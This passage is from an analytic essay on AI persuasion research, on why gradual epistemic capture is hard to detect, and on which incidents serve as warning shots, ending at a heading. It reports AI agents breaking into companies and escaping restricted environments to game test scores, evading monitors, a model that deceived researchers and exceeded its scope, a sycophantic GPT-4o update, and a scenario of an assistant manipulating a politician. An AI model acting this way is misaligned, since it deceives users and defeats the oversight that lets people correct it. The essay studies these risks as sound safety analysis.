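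But the AI provider holds most of these logs and may have an interest in the result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that companies could affect political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An outsider investigating such a decision would need the company's permission to see the evidence. Some persuasion will not appear in any provider's logs, because a persuasive model can be small enough to run on a laptop. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave a small open model of this kind extra training to choose persuasive replies. The training raised its effect from about 6 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger model from OpenAI.

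### What experiments show about immediate effects

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are among the largest on AI persuasion. The researchers asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with political statements, and most then talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points on average. Two other leading models, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, moved them by about 10 and 9 points.

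Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added about 0.4. Training after the main run also mattered, as two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. A developer could therefore make an assistant noticeably more persuasive, perhaps without meaning to, in what users see as a routine update.

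The same pattern appeared in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that favoured one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. The models again relied mostly on facts and evidence, some of it wrong. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

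#### When the AI had to write like a person

These experiments left open whether a skilled person could do as well. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in a 2026 preprint, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political, so the results measure the effect of the argument rather than the effect of merely using AI.

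The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. Most of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

The AI normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to similar delays and about 50 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, this number closely predicted how persuasive a group was, so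 the AI's advantage probably came from the quantity of information rather than any special psychological skill.

A fake person who answers in under a second with 300 words is easy to spot. Participants rated the AI as more human-like when it was restricted to slower, shorter answers, but a covert account that answers this way loses the AI's lead over the best human persuaders. An assistant that everyone knows to be an AI system can use the fast, long answers that persuade best, and it breaks no rule by doing so. Thousands of covert accounts that each argue as well as a champion debater would still be a formidable campaign.

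The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI model or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Linch objects that the stakes were fractions of a pound, and that people may decide differently about real donations. He is right, but small sums don't obviously favour the AI over the canvassers.

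All of these figures describe what happened immediately after a conversation. Much of the effect later fades.

### How many people it takes to see a shift

An effect of 10 points is easy to find, but a smaller one needs far more people. The number needed in each of two groups is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the true average shift, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. The random error in the difference between two group averages is about σ√(2/n), and for a reliable test δ must be 2.8 times this error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real shift. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives the formula. If σ is 25 on a 100-point scale, n is 9,800/δ².

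| True average shift | People needed in each group | Similar effect in the 2025 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | One conversation with a leading model |
| 2 points | 2,450 | Telling the model to use facts |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | Tailoring the argument to the individual |

Detecting a shift half as large requires polling four times as many people. Two ordinary opinion polls of 1,000 people each could reliably detect a shift of about 3.1 points, but not one much smaller. Even then, the pollsters would know only that opinion had moved, not why.

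Researchers can reduce these numbers by surveying the same people twice. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the test for a half-point shift needs about 14,100 people per group instead of 39,200. This only works if the first survey took place before the influence began. If people had already been using the assistant for two years, their first answers would already reflect its influence.

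#### When no unexposed group is left

The calculation assumes that the comparison group has not been exposed. Suppose an assistant shifts its users' opinions by 2 points, and 90% of the comparison group use it too. The two groups differ by 0.2 points, and detecting that difference takes 245,000 people in each group. If everyone in both groups uses the assistant, the expected difference is zero, and no sample is large enough to detect the shift, even though everyone's opinion has moved.

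The alternatives are all weaker. Comparing this year's opinions with those of five years ago mixes the assistant's effect with everything else that has happened since. Comparing heavy users with light users has a similar problem, because the two groups also differ in age, education and many other ways. Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to give up their assistants for a month, but those people would keep many of the opinions they had already formed and would go on talking to friends who still used one. A provider could test two versions of its assistant on randomly chosen users, but this would show only how the versions' effects differ and would miss any influence they share.

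Releasing an assistant a year later in randomly chosen towns than in the rest would work better. Someone would have to arrange this before the release, and the company would have to accept a year of lost customers in those towns. It is largely too late to do this for assistants that hundreds of millions of people already use.

### Why so little shows up outside experiments

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, doubts that AI's skill at persuasion will show up in elections or opinion polls as strongly as some people claim. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he argues that getting someone's attention is harder than changing their mind once they are in a conversation. Experiments get people's attention by paying them to take part.

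The covert operations support him, since their operators all depended on an audience that somebody else had built. In the Rybar case, tweets from one prompt drew between 57 and more than 150,000 views, which probably reflected the size of the accounts' followings more than the wording. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and that researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. In the October 2026 report, OpenAI found that stories placed with established news outlets apparently reached more people than fake social media accounts did.

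Cost estimates support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is cheaper, but not by enough to transform politics. Hackenburg and colleagues concede it would be hard to get people outside a paid study to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot, the typical length of a conversation in their opinion experiments.

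Simon's argument applies best to someone who has to find an audience, and much less well to an assistant, whose users come to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Most of these conversations involve no attempt to persuade, so the experimental effects may not carry over, but lack of attention can't be the reason.

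Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a conclusion similar to Simon's by a different argument. He accepts that AI systems beat professionals in experiments, but thinks such experiments are contrived. He places today's systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping what large groups believe, because he sees them having little influence in the world. He says he gives this general impression more weight than the experiments. He also acknowledges that the experiments may understate what the models can do, since ethics boards rarely let researchers lie as freely as the accounts on r/ChangeMyView did.

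Whether his weighting is right depends on how likely people would be to notice large effects if they existed. We can work this out with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that AI systems are already having large effects on public opinion, and then sees no sign of them. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody reports large effects if there are none.

If there is a 30% chance that large effects exist, and people would notice them 80% of the time, the chance that they exist and nobody sees them is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The chance that there are none is 0.7. Given that nobody has seen any, the probability that they exist is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.7), or about 8%.

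If people would notice only 20% of the time, the first figure becomes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.7), or about 26%. The lack of visible effects then lowers the original 30% only slightly.

The 30% is only an example. No study has measured the chance of noticing, and it can't be the same for every kind of influence. A campaign of fake accounts large enough to change national politics would have many operators, accounts and unpaid bills, and several companies and governments are looking for such campaigns. An 80% chance of noticing one seems reasonable, which would make Linch's inference fairly strong. For a shift of one or two points among all the users of a popular assistant, the chance may be below 20%. Nobody would have broken a rule, ordinary polls would be too small to detect the shift, and most comparison groups would be using the assistant too.

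Waiting longer helps only if each year brings a new chance to notice the effects. If that chance is an independent 20% each year, five years without a visible case would reduce the 30% to about 12%. But if people have missed the effects because nobody kept an unexposed group for comparison, they will miss them next year for the same reason, and more years without a visible case are almost no evidence.

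## Whether gradual epistemic capture is harder to notice

Ordinary opinion polls can miss a shift of one or two points. Epistemic capture would be a much larger change, so one might expect people to notice it without a survey. The argument that they wouldn't has four premises:

1. People judge change by comparing the present with the recent past.
2. People whom an AI system has influenced do not feel influenced.
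3. The people who should raise the alarm are among those influenced.
4. No single step crosses a line that people have agreed on.

Each of the four premises rules out one way a society could notice gradual capture. If all four hold, people forget how things used to be and can't sense the influence on themselves, no outsider is left to point it out, and no step breaks a rule. But a society may need only one of these ways to notice, so the argument could fail if even one premise is false.

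### Comparing the present with the recent past

The evidence on whether people notice gradual change less readily than sudden change is mixed. Writers on slow change often mention the myth of a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils. A healthy frog jumps out when the water gets uncomfortable, and in any case the behavior of frogs is not evidence about people.

The experiment that best fits the argument has not held up. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with someone else's estimate of the amount. Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found that an approved estimate was off by more than 10%. Half of them saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. The other half saw accurate estimates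 for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. From then on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

In a second study, the approval rates were 43% in the gradual group and 12% in the abrupt group. Participants then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group's average guess was $11.14, compared with $10.23 for the abrupt group. The slow rise seemed to have changed how much money people saw in the jar, as well as what they were willing to approve.

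Bazerman no longer stands by these claims. In February 2025, he wrote that a direct replication of one of the studies, in which he took part, did not confirm the original results. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino disclose who handled the data. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a database of replication attempts, also lists one failed replication, which may be the same one. The 2009 numbers can't support the claim that gradual misconduct is harder to spot than sudden misconduct, though one failed replication doesn't prove that it is as easy to spot.

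Weather provides better evidence, because the climate changes slowly and many people comment on the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of tweets about weather in each county and week with how far the temperature was from the local average for 1981–1990. People tweeted more about the weather when cold weeks were unusually cold and when hot, humid weeks were unusually hot. But where a cold week had been 3°C colder than the old average for more than five years in a row, people no longer tweeted more about it. They seemed to treat the weather of two to eight years ago as normal.

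Extreme temperatures also made tweets about other subjects more negative, and this effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure, so people had not simply adapted to the weather when they stopped remarking on it.

Moore and colleagues then applied this shifting idea of normal to climate projections for a high-emissions future. The United States gets much warmer over the century compared with the fixed 1981–2010 average. But compared with the weather of the preceding years, a typical year is only slightly warm, and 26% of years seem cooler than normal.

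If people judged AI over the same window, by 2031 their idea of normal would no longer include any year before ChatGPT. That is a guess, since nobody has measured the window for AI. Tweets are also a poor measure of what people have noticed. A farmer may stop tweeting about hot summers and still know that they are hotter than those of his childhood. The public did learn about climate change, because meteorologists had kept temperature records for well over a century.

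People who can see the whole record notice slow change but judge it less serious. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 799 people learned about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trends. People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. A gap remained when the researchers drew a trend line on the temperature graph, so the temperature group had not just overlooked the trend.

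In a follow-up with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake data thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although neither series contained one.

A rating of 6.6 shows that these participants noticed the change, but they had eighty years of data on one graph. Someone living through the change usually has only their memory.

### How a moving baseline hides a drift

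A calculation can separate the effect of slowness from the effect of the baseline. Suppose a researcher tracks the percentage of bills that a parliament passes exactly as its AI adviser drafted them. The true value rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, and the monthly readings vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 2 points.

If the researcher compares each month with the one before, the expected gap is 0.2 points. Both readings are noisy, so the gap has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points. The drift is therefore 0.07 standard deviations, far too little to notice.

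The average of the previous twelve months is a steadier baseline. Those months lie 6.5 months back on average, so the expected gap is 6.5 × 0.2 = 1.3 points. The gap's standard deviation is 2√(1 + 1/12), or about 2.1 points, so the expected gap is about 0.6 standard deviations. It never gets larger, because the baseline rises as fast as the indicator.

With one fixed reading from the start, the gap grows every month. After 36 months it is 7.2 points, or about 2.5 standard deviations.

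| Months since the drift began | Gap from last month | Gap from the previous 12 months' average | Gap from one fixed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 36 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

Comparing each reading with the previous month's hides the change more than its slowness does. Against a fixed baseline, a slower drift only takes longer to find. With the drift halved to 0.1 points a month, the gap would reach 2.5 standard deviations after six years instead of three. Against the previous month's reading, even a drift of 2 points a month, ten times the original rate, would produce a gap of only 0.7 standard deviations.

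A researcher who kept all 36 readings would do better still. A straight line fitted through them would have a slope about six times its standard error, which is very strong evidence of drift. Even the twelve-month comparison would give a hint to someone who kept a tally, because the gap would exceed two standard deviations in about 8% of months, compared with 2% without drift. But the tally is a fixed record, which people who rely on memory don't keep.

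All of this assumes that the reading means the same thing over time. A count of unamended bills probably does, but a survey asking people whether they rely on AI too much probably doesn't, because their idea of "too much" may change along with their habits. The share who say yes could stay at 30% for ten years while people's reliance on AI doubled.

The researcher would also have to explain the drift. Members might amend fewer bills because they have stopped reading them, or because the drafts have improved.

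### Whether people feel influenced

The best evidence on whether people can tell that an AI system has influenced them comes from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, a study partly by researchers at Anthropic, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs, made moral judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their own values.

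The researchers compared the stronger model's ratings with those of human raters, and over 95% fell within one level of the human ratings. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since a mild case rated as moderate would count as agreement.

The model flagged signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. These users had adopted false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for example that intelligence agencies were watching them, and some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, users had acted in ways they regretted or that didn't fit their values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases.

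Most of the users with distorted beliefs kept them, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Users who had sent the messages often regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me".

Part of the contrast comes from how the study found its cases, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people notice a bad action but not a false belief. The study used regret as a main sign that someone had acted against their own values, so its count will miss many people who did the same and never regretted it. It also found nobody who had adopted moral judgements that weren't their own, which could mean that this never happens or that the people it happens to can't tell.

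The researchers think both rates are probably lower bounds. Users may act on Claude's advice after the conversation and never return to describe what happened. Some who regret it may not tell Claude, and others may never realise they have anything to report. The first model also wrongly discarded about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk. But false alarms can noticeably inflate rates this small. If the stronger model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, those errors would make up about a fifth of the 0.048%.

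Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion also received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This may be partly because the false beliefs usually started as the user's own suspicions. Claude confirmed a suspicion with flattering emphasis, and the user built on it and returned for more confirmation. To such a user this feels like being right, so a company that waits for complaints would hear little from the people most affected. The researchers also acknowledge that many people may simply like to defer.

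The share of rated conversations with this potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The change was visible because someone had kept the older records. But the researchers could not tell whether the change was in Claude, in its users, or only in which users leave ratings.

Without a comparison group, the study can't show that Claude caused the beliefs, which some users may have held for years. The researchers also saw each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over several months. The false beliefs they could recognise were mostly extreme. Someone who thinks a dead relative is stalking him will worry his family, even if he isn't worried himself. Epistemic capture would more likely consist of ordinary, defensible opinions that lean the same way across millions of people, and no single conversation would reveal that pattern.

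People probably often fail to notice an AI's gradual influence on them, but the same is true of influence from newspapers and teachers, even when it is harmless. A reader who changes his mind about rent control after seeing good data feels that he has learned something, and so does a reader who saw only the half of the data that favoured one side. Because people are poor judges of whether they have been influenced, someone else has to detect it.

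### Whether anyone else would object

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI in government, describes a politician whose AI assistant tries to make him distrust a longtime adviser. It tells him that the adviser is secretly undermining him. His chief of staff, who leaves much of his own job to an AI, mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think-tank report fabricated by an AI finds that the adviser's foreign-policy suggestions have been consistently poor. Constituents, some of them fictitious, write in to demand action on an issue the adviser told him to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the assistant gives him the weakest it can find.

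The politician is wrong to count reports that trace back to the same AI system as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose he starts with a 1% probability that his adviser is disloyal and then gets six reports, each three times as likely if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds of disloyalty by 3⁶ = 729, and the probability rises to 88%. If all six trace back to the same AI system, together they are worth no more than one report, and the probability should be about 3%.

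He could find this out by tracing each report to its source, but he has little reason to try because the assistant has usually been right. Once he ignored its warning, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Officials who check everything will also work more slowly than those who don't. The scenario is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that highly capable AI systems are trying to deceive people, that they may collude with one another, and that no one has taken precautions against them.

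Others think that society would push back. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* attributes this view to a friend, though its author disagrees. The friend sees power as something like an efficient market, in which competitors soon eliminate any unusual advantage. The friend argues that a computer can be hacked suddenly, but people adapt to new tricks and resist when strange things happen, even if they can't explain them.

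People can resist in this way without feeling influenced. The adviser in the story knows that he is loyal. A company that loses a government contract because of an AI-written report has a strong reason to commission another report. A commenter on the essay notes that power over other people is zero-sum, so anyone who gains it takes it from someone who would rather keep it.

The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained enormous power even though many people had reasons to stop them, and that an AI system could do the same through human proxies. It could support several of them, wait for a crisis as Lenin did, and then back whoever was doing best. But these are odd examples of a takeover that nobody notices, because Hitler and Lenin wrote about their plans years in advance and their opponents could see what they were after. Their careers show that pushback can fail, which matters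 for whether an alarm leads to action, but not that a society can fail to notice a takeover.

A rival AI system might also expose the lie. The essay about the politician gives this as a weak reason for hope, because the rival may prefer to collude or may not have access to the evidence. Even if the two systems argue in front of the politician, he may pick one to trust or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. The essay also cites how long tobacco executives insisted that smoking was safe. That comparison works less well for the public, which had less to gain from believing smoking was safe and eventually learned that it wasn't.

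Pushback should work best when influence gives a person, party or company an unexplained advantage, because the losers have a motive to investigate and often know something the winners don't. It should work worst when the drift favours nobody. For example, if every party's researchers use similar assistants and the parties' programmes slowly converge, no party loses to another, so none has much reason to ask why.

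The people most likely to object would then be those who use AI very little, and there are still many of them. The essay about the politician predicts that they will lose out to people who trust AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on the same prediction about competition. If that prediction is wrong, or takes decades to come true, many people will still be able to object.

### Steps too small to object to

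Governments have adopted AI largely in the open. The same essay cites US defense secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 announcement that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Legislative staff use AI assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates. Each step has a sensible justification, and none hands a decision over to AI.

Suppose an official starts reading only an AI assistant's summaries, later lets it choose which ones he needs, and finally has it draft his replies. At some point he has stopped making the decisions, but nobody could say exactly when. Voters can similarly fail to notice a democracy eroding when each step is lawful.

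People do object to some steps. The essay mentions a candidate for the leadership of a Canadian party who campaigned against AI taking jobs and was then found to be answering voters on Reddit with ChatGPT, though his staff may have been responsible. This was embarrassing because many voters still expect a politician to answer them himself. In five years they may not, and the same conduct would then embarrass nobody. Informal standards like this shift as people get used to new conditions, just as their idea of normal weather does.

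A threshold that people write down in advance doesn't move by itself, so a steady drift will eventually cross it. The lake experiments by Liu and colleagues show how this can help, because a lake either freezes or doesn't, even when the temperature changes gradually. A parliament could ask every year whether its members had rejected even one bill that an AI system drafted. The first "no" would attract more attention than a fall in the rejection rate from 2% to 1%.

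It might also mislead people. Many participants who saw the lake data perceived a sudden shift that never happened, and the public might likewise perceive a sudden change and blame it on whatever else was in the news that year. Still, gradual capture seems harder to notice now mainly because few people have tried to draw such lines. People would be wise to agree on these lines before they start asking an AI adviser where to draw them.

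### Compared with a slow intrusion

A moving baseline can hide both gradual epistemic capture and a slow network intrusion. If administrators define normal traffic by the past twelve months, they will treat the activity of an intruder who arrived five years ago as normal.

The other three premises apply much less to intrusions. Engineers can check a server's accounts against an approved list, so they don't have to sense an intruder's presence. If the intruder has tampered with their monitoring tools, an outside firm can bring its own, and nobody has persuaded the firm's staff that the intruder belongs there. Every unauthorised login also breaks an existing law, even if nobody sees it.

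Gradual epistemic capture is probably harder to notice than an equally slow intrusion, mainly because people lack an independent record and observer to check it. Better records would narrow the gap but not close it, because there is no approved list of opinions to compare with people's actual opinions.

Sudden influence is easier to notice than gradual capture. If an AI adviser talks a minister into signing a decree in one evening, he may not feel manipulated either, but his colleagues remember what he thought that morning. Most of them have not discussed the decree with the adviser, and they can see that it breaks with normal practice. A sudden blackout is even easier to notice because everyone affected sees the lights go out.

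## Which incidents serve as warning shots

Everyone notices a blackout, but people who blame it on a storm will learn nothing about AI from it. An incident works as a warning shot for an AI takeover only if it meets five conditions:

1. People see that something is wrong.
2. They trace it to AI.
3. It alarms people who are able to act.
4. It points to the larger danger, beyond the fault that caused this particular incident.
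5. It comes before the point of no return.

Even then, the response may be too weak. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, gives a longer list of eight criteria, which adds that the event should be sudden and unexpected, that it should turn people against further AI development, and that somebody should have a policy ready. The essay considers pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an appropriate response. Its best evidence is Covid-19, which caused 15 to 35 million excess deaths, yet society has since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. Because the essay argues for a halt, it naturally sets a high bar for an appropriate response, but the pandemic example is troubling even with a lower one.

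What people learn from an event also depends on what they already think. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how seeing a computer talk convinced its author that AI would surpass human intelligence in their lifetime, but gives more credit to the years they had spent working out what such an event would mean. The essay also says that several earlier warning shots failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is preparing for such events, especially ambiguous ones.

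A more basic doubt concerns the fourth condition. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it. Any disaster that leaves people time to react would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might not see what it implies about stronger ones.

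### The 2026 intrusions

The Hugging Face intrusion met the first two conditions quickly. The earlier signs inside OpenAI had not met the third condition, because they did not alarm the leaders who could have stopped the tests.

After July, the people able to act were alarmed. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the intrusion as one of two developments that underscored the growing risks of more capable AI. The other was preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability.

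Whether the intrusion pointed to a larger danger is more debatable. The earlier essay *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* predicted that catching a model in a clear attempt to subvert security and escape would be an adequate warning shot. The agents did subvert security at two companies, but they seem to have done it mainly to get better test scores. People will disagree about whether the incident shows AI systems overriding human limits or a badly isolated test.

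The agents' goal of getting a test score is only partly reassuring. They may stop once they have the score, but about 700 of them joined a break-in without needing any hostile aim.

Both views came up at a US Senate hearing on 30 September. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, said, "These are our warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He called AI agents "a product" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

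The intrusions appear to have met the fifth condition, since OpenAI could still shut its agents down and Hugging Face could still lock them out.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It also shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

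OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October and had cut off internet access for the training.

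OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

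On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported several more vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

Eleven days was evidently enough to find and repair security flaws, but probably not to explain why the agents kept trying to get out, since METR had said that such an inquiry could take weeks or months. The repairs make the next escape harder without making a model less inclined to attempt one.

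OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

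OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the cancellation. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the model's gains in professional work and efficiency, but gives no test results on whether it stays within its instructions. Shelving a finished model is expensive, so OpenAI clearly took the problem seriously. But seven weeks is a short delay, and outsiders can't yet tell whether it solved the problem.

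### What governments did

Governments investigated the intrusions mostly under laws written for other purposes. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing material, privacy policies, and documents about their security incidents and safeguards. According to a source cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, the inquiry focuses on possible consumer protection violations, and the agency plans to make executives testify.

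The FTC is examining the intrusions under its power to investigate unfair and deceptive practices, although a hacked company is not a typical misled consumer. Its choice of category reflects its legal powers more than its staff's views on how dangerous AI is.

Hawley's emphasis changed in a similar way. When he opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, he cited recent warnings about AI's existential risk, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. By the hearing three weeks later, he was criticising "all of this talk about the end of the world" and proposing to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. His bill could still reduce the danger, because a company that has to pay for break-ins has a reason to prevent them. But liability works best when a victim can sue a defendant in a working court, which might not be possible after a successful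 takeover.

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which controls its internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public, with good reason, as OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

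The White House chose a voluntary agreement, which six companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers in the one-page accord: controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, and Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that companies could stop being morally bound.

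On the same day, the president ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, to convey the technology's promise, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order does not show the hostility to further development that *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says a warning shot must produce.

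On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. After Anthropic's models used government systems without permission in October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force also told the industry to report and repair incidents immediately.

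Congress has been slower to act. In November, Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reported that Senator Maggie Hassan was still urging it to pass AI safety legislation. She was responding to a federal test in which four chatbots supplied information useful for planning terrorist attacks, a danger that comes from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting alone.

The intrusions therefore changed what developers do much more than they changed the law, but they at least made officials ask whether companies can control their own models.

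### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. People noticed almost immediately and posted examples online. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI later said that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

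This incident easily met the first two conditions. Investigators could trace it to a single update that one company released on a known date, and OpenAI admitted the cause. The incident also alarmed the people able to act, and OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly.

But most people treated the update as an embarrassing product fault. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework for severe harms ten days before releasing the update (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), and it did not add persuasion back after the episode.

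The incident deserved more attention as a sign of lost control. In a single weekend, one training change unintentionally altered how an assistant treated the beliefs of a huge number of people. The developer's tests missed the change, and users initially rewarded it. The public caught the problem because the flattery was crude enough to produce funny screenshots. An equally broad change that made the assistant slightly more favourable to one side of a political question would probably have been harder to notice.

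The incident can also be interpreted as less worrying, because people caught the problem within days even though nobody had set up a special monitoring system. This is good evidence that users can recognise a sudden change in an assistant they use every day.

### Delusion and self-harm after long chatbot use

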